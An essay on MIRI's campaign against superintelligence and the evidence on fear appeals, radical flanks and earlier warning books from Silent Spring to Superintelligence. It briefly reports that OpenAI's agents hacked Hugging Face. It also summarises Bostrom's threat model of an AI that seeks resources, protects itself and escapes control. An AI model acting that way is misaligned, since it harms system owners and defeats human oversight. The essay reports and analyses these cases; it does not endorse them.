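A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Many health campaigns use fear appeals, but experts disagree about whether they work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers them ineffective. Critics think fear appeals make people defensive and rarely succeed.

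In the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, the success of a message about a threat depends on how severe people think the threat is, how likely they think it is to affect them, whether they think the proposed remedy would work, and whether they think they could carry it out. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people who see a serious threat and believe in the remedy try to deal with the danger. People who see the threat but no workable remedy try to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message.

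MIRI describes a threat that could hardly be more severe and would affect everyone, but its remedy is the weak part of its message. A reader who fears superintelligence can't stop it alone, the way a smoker who fears lung cancer can stop smoking. They can write to a representative or pledge to march, but the treaty would need the agreement of the United States and China. MIRI also argues that seemingly easier remedies, such as safety standards, would fail. A reader who believes this but doubts that governments will ever sign the treaty has no remedy left, and Witte's model predicts that such a reader will tend to avoid the subject.

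In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies and found that fear appeals generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The appeals worked better when the message also described a remedy. There is much less evidence about behaviour than about attitudes, at least for vaccines. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in vaccination rates between people shown a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal and people shown one without.

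Dire messages may even backfire. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg (2011) reported two experiments on global warming that he ran with Robb Willer. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 students read news articles that opened with the same facts, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed that people generally get what they deserve. In the other, 45 volunteers watched a video of children in danger. Those who had first unscrambled sentences about justice, a task meant to strengthen their belief in a just world, became more sceptical and less willing to change how they lived.

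This would be bad news for MIRI, since everyone being killed by a machine that a few companies built is about as unjust as an outcome can be. But Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, called the original studies underpowered, meaning their samples were too small to give a reliable answer. They planned to repeat the work with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many. Until a larger test confirms the finding, it is little more than a reason for caution.

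Larger experiments suggest that the effect of gloomy messages depends on what a campaign wants people to do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12% according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But none of the 11 got people to do more of an effortful tree-planting task, and about half led them to do less. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) compares 17 ways of getting people to campaign on climate change, tested on 31,324 Americans. The Stanford Daily summarized the main result in its headline, *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

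If AI is similar, MIRI's message should be good at getting people to share a clip of Soares but less good at getting them to go to Washington. Talking more about the remedy might help, though not reliably. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of “The 2024 State of the Climate”* describes two studies in which psychologists rewrote scientific warnings in different styles. Stressing what people could do brought modest improvements among Democrats, but the psychologists found it hard to change anyone's intentions.

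### Does the threat of extinction move people?

The closest thing to a test of the book's argument is a survey of the audience at Soares's book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

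About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change. The 15 people who already knew a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Newcomers moved most, which is encouraging for MIRI because they resemble the readers it wants. But the study had no comparison group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. People answered the second survey straight after hearing him, when some may have felt they ought to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. They had also chosen to attend, and their average answer before the talk was already ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

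In a broader sample, extinction did poorly against other reasons to worry about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, about five weeks after the book came out. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first, children ranked near the top, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

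This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how much any of them changes a person's mind. Somebody who found all four messages persuasive still had to call one the least compelling. The respondents were also guessing what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, which people often don't know about themselves. And with only three messages for each theme, one bad sentence can distort a theme's average, as a line about AI being a good therapist did for the mental health theme.

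Trippenbach and colleagues think a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but that people will then dismiss it because they defend themselves against reminders of death. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and they want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, hoping this will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. That is possible, but a voter worried about jobs might be satisfied by retraining schemes that do nothing about superintelligence.

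A real incident may persuade people who distrust warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people rated a script as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

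Engagious also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping a weak argument about AI making people dumber. The report also gives no group sizes, so the result is only suggestive. But it fits the self-reference problem that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, in which people struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. MIRI can now point to the attack instead of the book's parables.

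### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts individuals from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain with more than 10,000 people, according to DIZH, a Zurich digital research programme. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. Hoes called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, in a post reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. She was therefore unlikely to have hoped for a result that helped people like Yudkowsky.

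This is the best-designed experiment on AI messages described here so far, and it is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. Its limits mostly concern institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiment does not show whether talk of extinction changes which subjects get funding, expert attention or new regulation. Committees have limited time for hearings, so attending to two dangers at once is harder for them than for individuals.

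The institutional version of the complaint holds only if talk of extinction brings AI companies more money or influence, and if that in turn reduces work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step and suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. The experiments can't settle this, because they measured what people thought after reading a text.

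### What does certainty add?

Few of these studies test the effect of certainty, the feature of MIRI's message that its allies dispute most. The Harvard survey suggests that people can move towards MIRI's view without accepting its confidence. After an hour with one of the authors, 35% of the audience still put the risk below 40%, and the average was far below the 95–99% that Scott Alexander attributes to MIRI.

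*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people that gives some idea of what stronger wording achieves. Some participants read that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and others read that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The first message improved knowledge of what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations, but it increased belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and didn't directly increase support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" neither helped nor hurt.

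MIRI can't copy even the plain message, because AI researchers don't agree that superintelligence would kill everyone. It can truthfully say that many of them take the danger seriously, but that is the kind of hedged claim incrementalists prefer. To test the effect of hedging directly, researchers could give people two versions of the same chapter, one saying everyone would die and the other saying everyone might. They would also need to ask whether readers trusted the writer, since much of the dispute is about credibility.

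### Radical flanks

A radical flank effect is the change that a movement's most extreme members cause in support for its moderates. The effect is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people judge the whole movement by its extremists. MIRI's allies would like to know which to expect from its call for a ban.

The sociologist Herbert Haines found signs of a positive effect in the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), he examined the income of civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Moderate groups received more money from outside donors as other black activists became more radical. But donors were also responding to many other things. The influence can also run the other way, since activists may turn to radical tactics because moderates are getting all the attention.

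*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, that avoided this problem. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a moderate one, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels from cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Its members either held peaceful events or used tactics such as dousing delivery trucks with blood and throwing stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group, measured on a different scale in each experiment.

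| The other group's demands and tactics | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, extreme tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Extreme demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Extreme demands, extreme tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, which is a small effect. Extreme demands made no clear difference to that support. MIRI's campaign most resembles the third row, since it makes an extreme demand by lawful means. Support for the moderate group was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

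An extreme demand did hurt the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group averaged 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end the eating of animals. Extreme tactics reduced support by about half as much. On this evidence, MIRI loses some of its own popularity by asking for a ban and does little for the incrementalists. The comparison with AI isn't exact, though, because most people eat meat and burn fuel, and demands to end either would change their lives at once, while a ban on superintelligence would take away something nobody has yet.

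In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, an earlier account of the research, notes that a United Nations climate conference took place at the same time. The researchers thought media coverage of the conference explained most of a rise in support for climate policies. People who had never identified with moderate climate groups tended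 to turn against such policies as they heard more about the protests, which the researchers saw as a sign of polarisation.

Other experiments had different results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the protesters and for climate policies, including a carbon tax, and did not benefit the moderates. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study from the same year in which extreme protesters also lost support, but people became more concerned about the climate and more willing to act. A positive effect is therefore possible but not reliable. Timing may partly explain the different results. Simpson and colleagues warn that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier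 to notice.

These findings about tactics have limited relevance to MIRI's campaign, which hasn't blocked any roads and relies on a book, interviews and a conditional promise to march. The negative effect may still be a danger, because Simpson and colleagues expect it to become more likely if opponents convince the public that a movement's factions are one group. The Dossier tried something like this after the attack on Sam Altman's home, when it blamed the whole movement's arguments.

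MIRI's demand might also help moderates by changing the options people compare. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that support for banning more powerful AI fell sharply when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for banning a local data centre also fell, from 57% of voters when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules to 38% when it came with safety rules and job protections. In the second case, 47% accepted the data centre. But each question offered only two options, so the poll can't show whether adding a ban to the list would lead more people to choose standards over no regulation, which is the effect that would help moderates.

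Support for milder laws may not depend on fear of extinction. Participants in focus groups that Engagious ran in July supported six measures, including government testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is consistent with Gretta Duleba's view that only a call for a worldwide halt needs the full argument.

### From the public to legislators

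Nearly all these researchers studied ordinary members of the public, while MIRI's strategy put policymakers first. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys on AI have covered politicians less than the public or AI experts. Legislators' actions also matter more than their opinions, and a senator who privately fears extinction may still vote against a ban because of party leaders, donors or concern about China.

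MIRI's message may suit legislators better than voters in one respect. Witte's model predicts that people act when they believe they can carry out the remedy, and a senator can introduce a bill or hold a hearing. But members of Congress probably have more doubts than voters about whether the remedy would work, because they know how hard it is to get a treaty signed and enforced. After contact with MIRI's authors or their book, Bernie Sanders proposed a ban, while Brad Sherman thought that even a pause was unlikely and asked for research. They differed on the remedy's prospects, which are decisive in Witte's model, though two politicians can't confirm a theory.

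Radical flank effects could also work differently in a legislature. The experiments measured how much people liked and identified with a moderate group. Legislators bargain, so a proposed ban could make them more willing to accept safety standards as a compromise, even if they disliked everyone involved. The proposal could equally let opponents describe any standard as the first step towards a ban. Haines's study comes closest to this question because he measured donations, but donors don't have to win a vote as legislators do.

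Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication about protest movements, describes a Belgian study of 25 issues in which large protests made new legislation more likely and frequent protests influenced government decisions. The study supports Raemon's view that the size of a march matters and gives some support to the LessWrong readers who wanted a smaller march first.

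## What happened after earlier books that warned of a technology?

Governments acted after several popular books warned of dangerous technologies, and they acted fastest when the harm was already visible and one country could deal with it alone. MIRI has neither advantage. Its campaign most resembles the one around Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 book on nuclear war. That campaign gained wide public support but never won the freeze on nuclear weapons it demanded.

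The table compares MIRI's book with five earlier ones. Paul Ehrlich's book is about population growth, which isn't a technology, but its failed forecasts make it a useful test. The last column lists what happened after each book, whether or not the book caused it.

| Book | Claim and certainty | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel Carson, *Silent Spring* (1962) | Careless use of pesticides is killing wildlife and may be harming people. Confident about wildlife, less so about cancer | Less spraying and more biological pest control | The United States ended most uses of DDT after 10 years |
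| Ralph Nader, *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) | Carmakers neglect safety. Confident | Federal safety standards | Congress passed a safety law after 9 months |
| Paul Ehrlich, *The Population Bomb* (1968) | Hundreds of millions of people will soon starve. Certain, with dates | Population control, by force if necessary | American funding for family planning after 2 years, and mass sterilisation in India after 7 |
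| Jonathan Schell, *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) | Nuclear war could end the human species. Possible, but people should act as if it were certain | Disarmament and a new way to settle disputes between states | A treaty abolishing one class of missiles after 5 years |
| Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | A superintelligence could escape control and take over the world. Heavily hedged | Research on control, and cooperation | Money for research within a year, but no ban |
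| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | A superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Nearly certain, without a date | An international ban | Bills in two countries after a year, neither of them law by December 2026 |

### What was under way before *Silent Spring*

In Distillations' *Beyond Silent Spring* (2017), the historian Elena Conis disputes the popular story that Americans loved the insecticide DDT until Carson revealed its dangers. When DDT first went on public sale in 1945, Minnesota banned it, New Jersey restricted it, and California and New York required a skull and crossbones on the label. Newspapers reported in 1949 that DDT had got into milk, and Congress discussed the insecticide in hearings on food safety throughout the 1950s. Chad Montrie's *The Myth of Silent Spring* traces American environmental protest back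 to the nineteenth century.

Dorothy Colson, a farmer in Georgia, spent the late 1940s trying to start a movement against DDT. She wrote to state agencies and manufacturers, and argued that a poison strong enough to kill honeybees could surely affect people. Experts told her that DDT had saved countless lives and never harmed anyone. She raised much the same worry as Carson more than a decade before her, but no movement followed.

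Carson had more evidence and a much larger audience. According to *How to Make a Villain*, an article on her reception, she was already known for three bestselling books about the sea. The New Yorker serialised *Silent Spring* before publication, and a national book club chose it. The chemical industry then gave it more publicity. One manufacturer threatened to sue the publisher, and another, Monsanto, printed 5,000 copies of a parody about a world without pesticides. Critics accused Carson of wanting to abolish pesticides, although she hadn't even asked for a complete ban on DDT. In April 1963, between 10 and 15 million people watched a CBS programme in which she appeared calmer than her main opponent.

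A month later, President Kennedy's scientific advisers largely supported Rachel Carson. In a passage reproduced in LitCharts' *Silent Spring*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway write that the advisers thought the weight of the evidence justified action, though they didn't call the hazards proven or certain.

The ban on DDT took another nine years. The founders of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) went to court in Suffolk County, New York, with evidence that ospreys were failing to breed and that their unhatched eggs contained high concentrations of DDT. In *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*, EDF credits this lawsuit with ultimately leading to the national ban, though it is describing its own achievement. In 1970 President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture, a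 department that also promoted farming. The EPA cancelled nearly all uses of DDT in June 1972.

American farmers had already given up most of their DDT use before the government banned it in 1972. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) reports that American use peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, and had fallen to about 13 million by 1971. It attributes this 84% drop to resistant insects, better alternatives, public concern and earlier government restrictions. Carson contributed to the public concern and probably to the restrictions, but the decline began before her book came out. MIRI, by contrast, wants governments to stop a technology that companies are investing more in every year.

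### How General Motors helped Nader

In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, a young lawyer named Ralph Nader argued that carmakers knew how to make safer cars and chose not to. His best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that he said was prone to go out of control. Nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff had begun hearings on the problem, with Nader's help, before the book came out.

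General Motors hired private detectives to look for something discreditable in Nader's life. They found nothing useful, and Nader discovered the investigation. In March 1966 the company's president apologised to him at a televised Senate hearing. This made Nader famous, and his book became one of the year's bestsellers. The safety bill was already before the Senate, but after the scandal a senator who opposed it would have seemed to side with the company. Both chambers passed the bill without a vote against, and President Johnson signed it in September.

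Nader sued General Motors for invasion of privacy, and the company paid him $425,000 to settle. He used the money for more campaigning. In 1970 he and Consumers Union, which tests products, founded the Center for Auto Safety to keep pressure on the new federal regulator.

Nader's most famous example, the Corvair, turned out to be weak. In 1972 a study for the federal auto safety regulator found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars. The 1966 auto safety law survived because the case for safety standards rested on tens of thousands of deaths in cars of every kind. MIRI's case for an immediate ban depends more on Yudkowsky and Soares being right about how training shapes an AI system's goals. If they were wrong, there might still be good reasons to regulate AI, but stopping it would be much harder to justify.

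The AI companies have mostly avoided General Motors's mistake. None is known to have sent detectives after Yudkowsky, as General Motors did with Ralph Nader, and several of their leaders responded to the alarm of 2026 by calling for slower development themselves. The hacking by OpenAI's agents did more for campaigners because it showed a company at fault to people who had never heard of MIRI, though a campaign can't plan for its opponents to discredit themselves.

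### Ehrlich's famine

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and in a revised edition he extended the period into the 1980s. He wanted population control, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

Ehrlich's argument began with how quickly populations double. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.02), and in many poor countries it was doubling in 20 to 30. Food production in these countries was falling a little further behind each year, and he saw no sign that families there were getting smaller. The arithmetic was correct, but farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice with much higher yields, and birth rates fell. By 2026, China, South Korea and much of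 Europe were worried about having too few children (Moss, 2026, *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*).

Ehrlich expected at least ten million people to starve each year in the 1970s, or 100 million over the decade. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites a widely accepted estimate of four to five million starvation deaths, most of them due to war. His minimum was at least 20 times too high. The share of people who go hungry has since fallen from about one in four to one in ten, while the world's population has more than doubled.

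Many experts had found the forecast plausible. Even Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on the new crops, thought they offered only a temporary reprieve (Kovarik, 2026, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*). Unlike Ehrlich, the biologist Barry Commoner blamed environmental damage more on badly chosen technology than on the number of people.

*The Population Bomb* also had a slow start. No major newspaper reviewed it for four months, according to Smithsonian magazine. Ehrlich promoted it at scores of events, but it climbed the bestseller lists only after Johnny Carson invited him onto *The Tonight Show* in February 1970. A count of its readers after one year would have missed most of its influence. The same could be true of MIRI's book, though few authors get a second chance like Ehrlich's.

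Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his scenarios as predictions. He had told readers that the scenarios were only possibilities, but he had also stated the famine itself as a certainty, and in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years. Critics remembered his boldest sentences and the book's title, which the publisher had preferred to *Population, Resources, and Environment*. Ehrlich disliked the title but admitted that it attracted attention.

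#### What the failed forecasts cost

Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says the work of Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, and his wife, Anne, encouraged India's sterilisation programme and China's one-child policy. In the mid-1970s, many Indian states required men and women to be sterilised before they could get water, ration cards or medical care, and officials sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone. Dorling also credits the couple with helping to make contraception and abortion more available to women.

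It would be wrong to blame Ehrlich alone for India's brutal sterilisation programmes. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, and the World Bank and several large foundations were pressing poor countries to reduce births. Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns but not this brutality. Still, a writer who tells governments that compulsion may be necessary can't be wholly surprised when they use it. MIRI's draft treaty likewise authorises force, though it requires an attacker to limit civilian harm and explain its actions. Even under those conditions, an attack could kill people over a threat that later proved imaginary.

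The harm to the environmental movement is harder to estimate. Kovarik writes that Ehrlich's book "both popularized and polarized" the movement. Zero Population Growth, the campaign group he helped to found in 1968, still exists as Population Connection (Nater, 2026, *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*). Congress created a national family planning programme in 1970 and passed several of its most important environmental laws over the next few years, when Ehrlich was at his most famous. His forecasts hadn't failed yet, so the harm to the movement came later.

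In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper within ten years. Simon won, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07. Kovarik notes that the prices had risen in earlier decades and rose again in the 1990s, so Simon was partly lucky in his timing. The bet still became a favourite story among people who think environmentalists exaggerate. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* (2026) called him a "false prophet" and named Al Gore, who campaigned on climate change, among his heirs, using a forecast from 1968 to discredit people who had made different ones.

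Careful authors get attacked too. Conservative writers have accused Carson of causing millions of deaths from malaria, although the American ban on DDT exempted public health uses. Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* explains that the World Health Organization stopped relying on DDT because mosquitoes had become resistant, partly through its overuse on farms. Carson's defenders can answer the charge by citing her own warning about resistance, while Ehrlich's have to argue that he was wrong only about the date.

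Yudkowsky and Soares put no date on the claim in their title, but Soares's ten-year estimate could prove wrong, as Ehrlich's prediction of famine did. If it does, people will quote it to him in 2036.

### Schell and the nuclear freeze

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell wrote about human extinction and sought a goal that no country could achieve alone. The book first appeared as three essays in The New Yorker in February 1982. The first described what a full-scale nuclear war would do to the United States and to life on Earth. The others discussed what it would mean to have no future generations, and a world of sovereign states that settle their disputes by war.

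Schell didn't claim to know that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He argued that the science was too uncertain to tell, but that nobody could rule extinction out, and the loss would be so complete that people had to act as though it were certain. This let him make an uncompromising demand without claiming to be sure of the outcome. Soares's comparison with a bus heading for a cliff is a similar argument, but the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the impression that he is certain.

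Reviewers often admired Schell's description of the danger but thought his remedy utopian. He wanted complete disarmament, which he believed would eventually require states to give up much of their sovereignty. The movement his readers joined asked for much less.

That movement was already two years old. Its demand came from Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who published a call in 1980 for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in part of western Massachusetts backed the idea that November. American and Soviet leaders had already discussed a freeze on nuclear material in the 1950s, and the US Senate had passed a non-binding resolution in 1970 to suspend the development of strategic weapons during arms talks. Schell gave the campaign a powerful description of what it was trying to prevent.

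The campaign grew quickly in 1982. A group called Ground Zero organised a week of events across the country in April, with support from unions, teachers and churches. On 12 June, perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York. Nine of the ten states that held votes on a freeze that year approved one. For comparison, by May 2026 about a thousand people had promised to join MIRI's march on Washington.

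#### What the movement won and lost

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in favour of a nuclear freeze, but the Senate rejected the idea. Polls showed that around seven in ten Americans supported a freeze. President Ronald Reagan opposed it, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many voters evidently agreed with the movement but chose a president for other reasons. The United States continued testing nuclear weapons until 1992.

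The movement may also have contributed to a 1987 treaty in which Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to admit each other's inspectors. The treaty went further than a freeze for those missiles but left most nuclear weapons untouched. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement considerable credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control. Others think Gorbachev mattered far more, or that Reagan had always disliked nuclear weapons. American protesters probably could not have produced a treaty without Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

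The treaty is the most encouraging precedent for MIRI, since it shows that hostile powers can accept inspections on their own territory. But the earlier refusals show that a freeze looks unfair to whichever country thinks it is behind. In the 1960s the Soviet government rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze because it feared being left permanently weaker. Twenty years later, Reagan objected that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages. MIRI tries to reduce this problem by setting the training limit in its draft below what both countries have already reached, but the country with more chips and better existing models would still start ahead.

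### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, made a large part of MIRI's argument in *Superintelligence*, eleven years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and to a smaller audience. He argued that a sufficiently capable AI system would seek resources and protect itself, whatever its goal. For example, a system whose only aim was to solve a mathematical problem might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. He illustrated the danger with a fable about sparrows who search for an owl chick to raise as a servant before any of them has learned how to tame an owl.

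In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom hedged far more than Yudkowsky and Soares did, and warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. He wanted researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone built a superintelligence, and developers to cooperate for everyone's benefit, but he didn't ask for a ban.

Reviewers found the book speculative but worth reading. The Economist thought much of it was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but found its questions important. The best-known reply from an AI researcher came from Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

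*Superintelligence* reached only number 17 on the New York Times list of science bestsellers for August 2014, but influential people read it. Elon Musk recommended it and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading researchers together to discuss AI safety, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

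In December 2015 Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI, which they presented as a safer alternative to leaving the technology to others. It became one of the companies that MIRI most wants to stop. Bostrom's book can't be the only reason they founded it, since both men had other sources for their interest in AI, but the book's history shows how a warning about a technology can lead people to build it. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming, and that the first one must be safe, may decide to build it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares give their readers less reason to draw that conclusion, because they say that a careful builder would fail too.

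No government banned superintelligence in the decade after Bostrom's book appeared. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposed duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but by then ChatGPT had made the technology widely familiar. The book more clearly affected who worked on AI safety and who funded it.

### Which differences matter most?

Carson and Nader could point to harm that people had seen for themselves, such as dead birds in their gardens or the death of someone they knew in a car crash. People could also see the remedy work. EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975) shows that DDT in the American diet fell by about 86% between 1970 and 1973. Outside Alaska and Hawaii, bald eagles slowly recovered from fewer than 500 breeding pairs in 1963. If MIRI's ban were adopted and worked, there would be no visible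 improvement, and after some quiet years voters might well ask why they were giving up useful technology to prevent a disaster no one had seen. The hacking incidents of 2026 were visible, but they are as much an argument for better security as for a ban.

Carson's allies also had a regulator to lobby. DDT products needed federal registration, so once the EPA existed, its head could cancel those registrations without another vote in Congress. Nader's supporters got a new agency with power over an industry that sold its cars in the United States. The country had no comparable agency for AI in 2026, which is why Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a new department along with their ban.

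The earlier books' remedies were also narrow. Chemical companies lost one declining product, but could still export it and sell it for a few permitted uses. Carmakers had to fit safer parts, but could pass the cost on to customers. MIRI's ban would take away the main project of some of the world's richest companies, which gives them much more reason to fight it.

The need for rival states to agree is probably the greatest obstacle. An American ban on DDT saved American ospreys even if farmers in other countries kept spraying, and safer American cars protected the people in them regardless of how Soviet cars were built. But an American ban on superintelligence would protect nobody if China then built it. Of the five earlier authors, only Schell demanded something that depended so completely on an adversary, and his movement won a partial treaty only after the adversary's leadership had changed.

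*Silent Spring* and *Unsafe at Any Speed* are therefore better precedents for the incrementalists than for MIRI. They support the idea that a popular book can help bring about mandatory safety standards, but they are little evidence that one can bring about a worldwide halt.

### Famous books are a biased sample

People remember Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* because things changed after it. A few months earlier, the radical writer Murray Bookchin had published *Our Synthetic Environment*, on much the same subject. Spiked's *The real story of Silent Spring* (2012) recounts that he had been warning since 1952 that chemicals in food could lead to mass poisoning. His language was more alarming than Carson's, and far fewer people remember him. This doesn't prove that moderation works better, because Carson was already a famous author and Bookchin wasn't. Spiked is hostile to Carson, but the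 dates aren't in dispute.

Such a sample can mislead badly. Suppose 100 books warn of a technology, five become famous, and governments pass laws after four of those five and none of the others. Someone who knew only the famous books would think a warning leads to a law 80% of the time, when the real figure is 4%.

MIRI's book is already a bestseller, so comparing it with other bestsellers would be fairer than comparing it with every published warning. That comparison is still less flattering than the usual list. William Vogt and Henry Fairfield Osborn both wrote bestsellers about overpopulation and scarce resources in 1948, twenty years before Ehrlich, and William and Paul Paddock wrote another, *Famine 1975!*, in 1967. Few people now cite any of these as a model for a campaign. Even the five earlier books in the table are a poor sample of failures, because Ehrlich was wrong but extremely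 widely read.

A fairer study would include every bestselling warning from a given period, chosen before anyone checked what governments did next, as well as laws that had no famous book behind them. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years trying to tighten American drug regulation when, in July 1962, newspapers reported that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress passed a stronger law within three months, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than two weeks after *Silent Spring* was published.
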